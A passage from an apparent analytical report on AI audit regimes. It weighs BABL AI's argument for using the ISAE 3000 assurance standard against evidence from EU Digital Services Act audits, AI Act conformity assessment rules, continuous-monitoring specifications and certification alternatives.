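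NIST's vocabulary has since changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, though existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. By October NIST was inviting organisations to help build a measurement science for super intelligence, still under the name NIST AI Consortium, and the expertise it sought still included governance and TEVV methods. NIST also continues to ask for public comments, as it did in November on the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so BABL AI can make its case whether or not it is a member.

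Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment to their agreements. The amendment limits what they can say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement, including that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may also reshare NIST's announcements and must send it drafts of outside articles for clearance. These limits should make it harder for an auditor to use membership as a selling point. They also make a member's silence about its work poor evidence that it did none.

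It is unclear whether BABL AI signed the amendment. In February 2026 the company added a note to Werner's launch announcement, citing its participation in AISIC as a sign of its commitment to AI oversight. The note predates the renaming by three months, so it does not show whether BABL AI belongs to the consortium now.

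## Audit standards and the European Union's rules

BABL AI argues that most of the rules AI auditors need already exist. In a May 2026 essay written with Max Rizzuto, a technical auditor at the company, Brown urged policymakers to stop redesigning the assurance profession and to build on ISAE 3000, the accountants' international assurance standard. Accountants have spent decades settling how independent an auditor must be and how much evidence an opinion needs. Brown wants AI auditors to adopt those standards and concentrate on deciding what to test AI systems against.

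### How ISAE 3000 would apply to AI

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has five roles. The responsible party owns what is being examined, and the measurer or evaluator measures it against the criteria. The engaging party commissions the work, the practitioner gives an opinion with either reasonable assurance or the weaker limited assurance, and the intended users rely on that opinion. One organisation can fill several roles. Gem, for example, owned its ranking tool, ran the bias test and hired BABL AI. A regulator could instead commission the audit, and a specialist firm could do the measuring. ISAE 3000 allows both arrangements, so an auditor can follow the standard even when the audited company pays for the audit and supplies nearly all the evidence.

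The audit criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The auditor can presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body has issued them, as with international accounting standards, but has to judge the suitability of criteria developed for a particular engagement. Most criteria for AI are still developed for particular engagements. BABL AI's researchers derived fourteen such criteria from New York's law, so the firm judges the suitability of criteria it wrote itself.

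Brown and Rizzuto concede that ISAE 3000 leaves three gaps:

- **Technical criteria.** Bias metrics vary with the use, the community and the law, and nobody has standardised safety criteria for generative systems.
- **Evidence about systems whose outputs vary.** A financial statement stays the same each time an auditor reads it, but a language model can score the same résumé differently on two runs.
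- **Auditors' skills.** The people best able to test an AI system often have little training in assurance, and experienced assurance practitioners often can't do the technical work.

Auditors can reach different conclusions about the same system if they check different numbers of outputs. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, an auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen outputs has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and one who checks 300 has about a 5% chance. ISAE 3000 requires sufficient evidence but does not specify how large a sample must be or whether a 1% failure rate is material.

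Brown gives less attention in the essay to oversight of the auditors. He writes that practitioners operate within "a regulated professional infrastructure (ideally)". Financial auditors usually do, but few places license or inspect AI auditors. A firm that cites ISAE 3000 may follow it carefully, but citing it does not put the firm under anyone's supervision.

### The Digital Services Act as a test

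Brown's main example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Brown, the European Commission "explicitly benchmarked" its audit rules to ISAE 3000 and referred to ISQM 1, the related standard for managing quality within audit firms. Brown also says that BABL AI took part in the advocacy that pushed the Commission toward these standards.

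The rules themselves, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), support only part of this account. They require reasonable assurance, defined as a high but not absolute level, and they use accountants' concepts such as materiality and professional scepticism. But "explicitly benchmarked" is too strong, because the articles and recitals name neither ISAE 3000 nor ISQM 1. In the template for audit reports, auditors simply state which auditing and quality management standards they used.

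BABL AI says it took part in the advocacy, but no submission from it has come to light. The European Commission (2023) reported 44 replies to the draft in its explanatory memorandum to the regulation, but did not name BABL AI. It said that some large auditing organisations preferred to apply existing audit standards, and that the parties it consulted were unanimous in proposing reasonable assurance. If BABL AI asked for the same things, it was one of many parties to do so. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Delegated Regulation* (2023), a submission from the technology industry, asked the Commission to acknowledge that international auditing standards should guide the meaning of its assurance terms, although the group also doubted that reasonable assurance was appropriate.

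Most auditors chose ISAE 3000 anyway. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the first 19 reports used it, all but those on Wikimedia and X. Accounting firms can use the standard to produce large compliance reports on a legal timetable, but it is unclear whether those reports reveal much about the algorithms.

One problem is that the regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. Deloitte noted that many audit providers and platforms had asked for this, and that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook's threshold began at seven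 infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. An auditor who considers this too lenient can say so, but the conclusion is still "positive with comments" if Facebook meets its own benchmark.

Holznagel thinks auditors must interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they assess whether a platform complies with its own reading of the law. The accounting firm EY had agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

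Brown accepts that the DSA audits were mostly procedural and that criteria for the behaviour of algorithms were largely missing, but blames the criteria, not the assurance framework. The framework, ISAE 3000, is also partly to blame. It requires suitable criteria, yet KPMG, one of the auditors, found that many platforms had defined benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit. Auditors commented on some of these benchmarks but still issued 17 reports under the standard.

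Auditors also did less technical testing than the regulation allowed. They must test an algorithmic system when they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and may do so whenever they think it necessary. The Commission suggested simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing. But in its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte, and argued that research, journalism and whistleblowers had already given ample reason to doubt the platforms' handling of recommendation algorithms.

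X's audits complicate Brown's example. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote one of the two reports not based on ISAE 3000. FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on a platform's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights and public health. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties and replaced it with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many conclusions on matters the Commission is investigating. BDO (2025) conducted its audit under ISAE 3000 and reached no conclusion where the Commission was investigating X for possible breaches. This one change of auditor shows that following ISAE 3000 does not protect against opinion shopping, though it cannot show that the standard makes audits lenient.

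The audits still find faults, particularly where the law is specific. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, of which 19 received a negative overall opinion. A single negative conclusion is enough for a negative overall opinion, though, and only 6% of conclusions on individual obligations were negative. Results were worst on the duty to notify people promptly of content decisions and tell them how to challenge those decisions, where 43% of reports were negative. No report was negative on the transparency and user-choice rules for recommendation algorithms. Auditors can check whether a notice went out on time much more easily than they can check whether an algorithm harms its users.

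### Who assesses a high-risk system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, to show whether the system meets the legal requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedures. The article was accepted in March 2026, four months before the EU amended the Act.

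First, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, determines whether it is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its use falls under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as biometrics, education and employment. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product safety law already requires a third party to assess that product.

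The provider then follows the procedure for its type of system:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider, with no notified body |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, without full use of them | A notified body |
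| AI in products such as toys, where the product is high-risk | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in vehicles and some other products | No AI Act assessment at present |

A notified body is an organisation a government has designated to carry out these assessments. For biometrics, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A provider that assesses itself must check both, and also that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark to show buyers and authorities that it takes responsibility for meeting EU rules.

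Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into more detailed ones. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For biometrics, standards can also determine whether an outside party has to be involved, as the table shows.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

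The delay gives standards bodies time to catch up. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the Official Journal now cites EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not answer Brown's question of how a particular system should behave.

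It therefore matters a good deal who writes the remaining standards, and the process has critics. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Brown writes in general terms that the field needs these standards, but that they will take time and that some technical claims will always be too novel or specific for a fixed conformity assessment. Brown has engaged with the Commission on the AI Act, according to Brown's author biography, which gives no details of what Brown asked for.

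The company's service pages are poor evidence of its policy positions. In *Digital Services Act Audit*, BABL AI offers to explain how to test "selection rates and impact ratios of protected categories as required by the law". Those measures come from New York's hiring law, and the DSA does not require them. The passage looks like text reused from the company's New York sales page rather than an interpretation of European law.

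### Readiness audits, certificates and legal assessments

A vendor that plans to sell a résumé-ranking tool in Europe in 2028 might first buy a readiness audit, in which a firm such as BABL AI compares the tool and its paperwork with the Act and lists what is missing. The audit is a private service with no legal effect.

The vendor might also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that would cover how it manages AI in general, not how this tool ranks people. The certificate also would not bring the legal presumption that comes with EN 18286, because ISO/IEC 42001 is a different standard.

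The vendor would still have to carry out the conformity assessment for this tool itself, because hiring is an Annex III use outside biometrics. It could pay BABL AI to help, but it would remain legally responsible to the authorities for any mistakes. The AI Act places heavier duties on hiring tools than New York's law does, but it does not require vendors to hire an outside auditor, so Europe is a less certain market for BABL AI than New York.

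Selling readiness work can also disqualify an auditor. In the DSA rules, the Commission told platforms to take particular care to avoid auditors that also provide them with non-audit services, which include assessing a platform's compliance for internal purposes. For platforms, this nearly answers Brown's question to New York about whether one firm could both advise and audit the same client.

### Continuous monitoring

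All of these checks can go out of date when a vendor updates its system. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, criticised companies in a 2026 letter to industry for relying on one-off and sample-based checks, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few of the companies it had examined were continuously monitoring for changes in performance, bias or failed controls.

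In *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, Brown (2026) quotes the letter and agrees with the criticism. Brown also describes a possible remedy, ETSI TS 104 008, a specification that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026. Under the specification, a company gathers all the requirements its system must meet and translates them into measurements and thresholds that software can check. The software then repeatedly collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's compliance status. The company can use the results to assess itself, or have an independent body review them. A certification body can also use them to maintain a "living certificate", which it renews or withdraws as new evidence arrives.

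The case for continuous monitoring is strong. An annual audit can miss a fault that appears the week after the auditors leave, but a monitor might detect it within days. Continuous checks also make it harder for a company to prepare a system specially for its audit.

Brown replies that someone has to examine the monitor first. A company might program it to raise an alarm if women's overall impact ratio falls below 0.8. The monitor could run perfectly for a year without detecting that the tool was rejecting Hispanic women at a much higher rate, because nobody had programmed it to check combined groups. If a second AI system checked the first, someone would still have to establish that the second one works. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem and says the chain of checks has to end with a qualified, independent professional who reviews the monitoring arrangements at a particular time.

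ETSI's specification supports much of this. According to Brown, it requires stakeholders to approve the measurements and thresholds before monitoring begins and again after significant changes. In a third-party assessment, the auditor must verify or formally accept them.

But the specification also lets a company assess itself, so it does not require Brown's independent professional. Brown's company sells that kind of review. A vendor that updates its model every week and decides which updates are significant can put off a new review for a long time. The monitor would keep reporting against measurements that nobody had reconsidered.

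### Certification or an auditor's opinion

The best argument for certifying AI products instead of relying on assurance opinions is that certification can take important decisions away from the company being examined. Under the DSA, platforms supply the benchmarks, choose the auditor and can replace one that criticises them. In product certification, a standards body or regulator sets the requirements beforehand. If the law requires a certificate, a product that fails cannot be sold, whereas an auditor's negative opinion does not by itself take anything off the market.

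In the European system that Jacobs and colleagues describe, a national accreditation body with public authority assesses and monitors the private bodies that check and certify products. An AI auditor who issues an ISAE 3000 opinion outside such a system may answer only to clients and perhaps a professional association.

Certification does not remove every conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Jacobs and colleagues also question whether procedures designed for other products suit AI. For example, if toy safety law lets a manufacturer assess a certain toy itself, the AI in that toy does not count as high-risk under the product route, even if it is the most dangerous part.

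Brown objects that AI systems change and behave differently in different settings, so fixed requirements will miss things that a professional using judgement might catch. That is a good reason to keep assurance opinions for unusual systems. It is less persuasive for hiring tools or facial recognition, where many companies sell similar products and buyers would benefit from a common minimum standard. A certifier would still need technical criteria, which are as scarce for certification as for ISAE 3000.

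In April 2026, Virginia's legislature directed its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether the state could create a framework for independent organisations that verify AI models or applications, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable metrics for risk exist, which standards and evaluation methods are available, and what other states do. Brown says these questions match the structure of ISAE 3000 "almost one-for-one". The standard does cover who may verify a system and how they should report but, as Brown and Rizzuto acknowledge, it does not establish whether the metrics exist.
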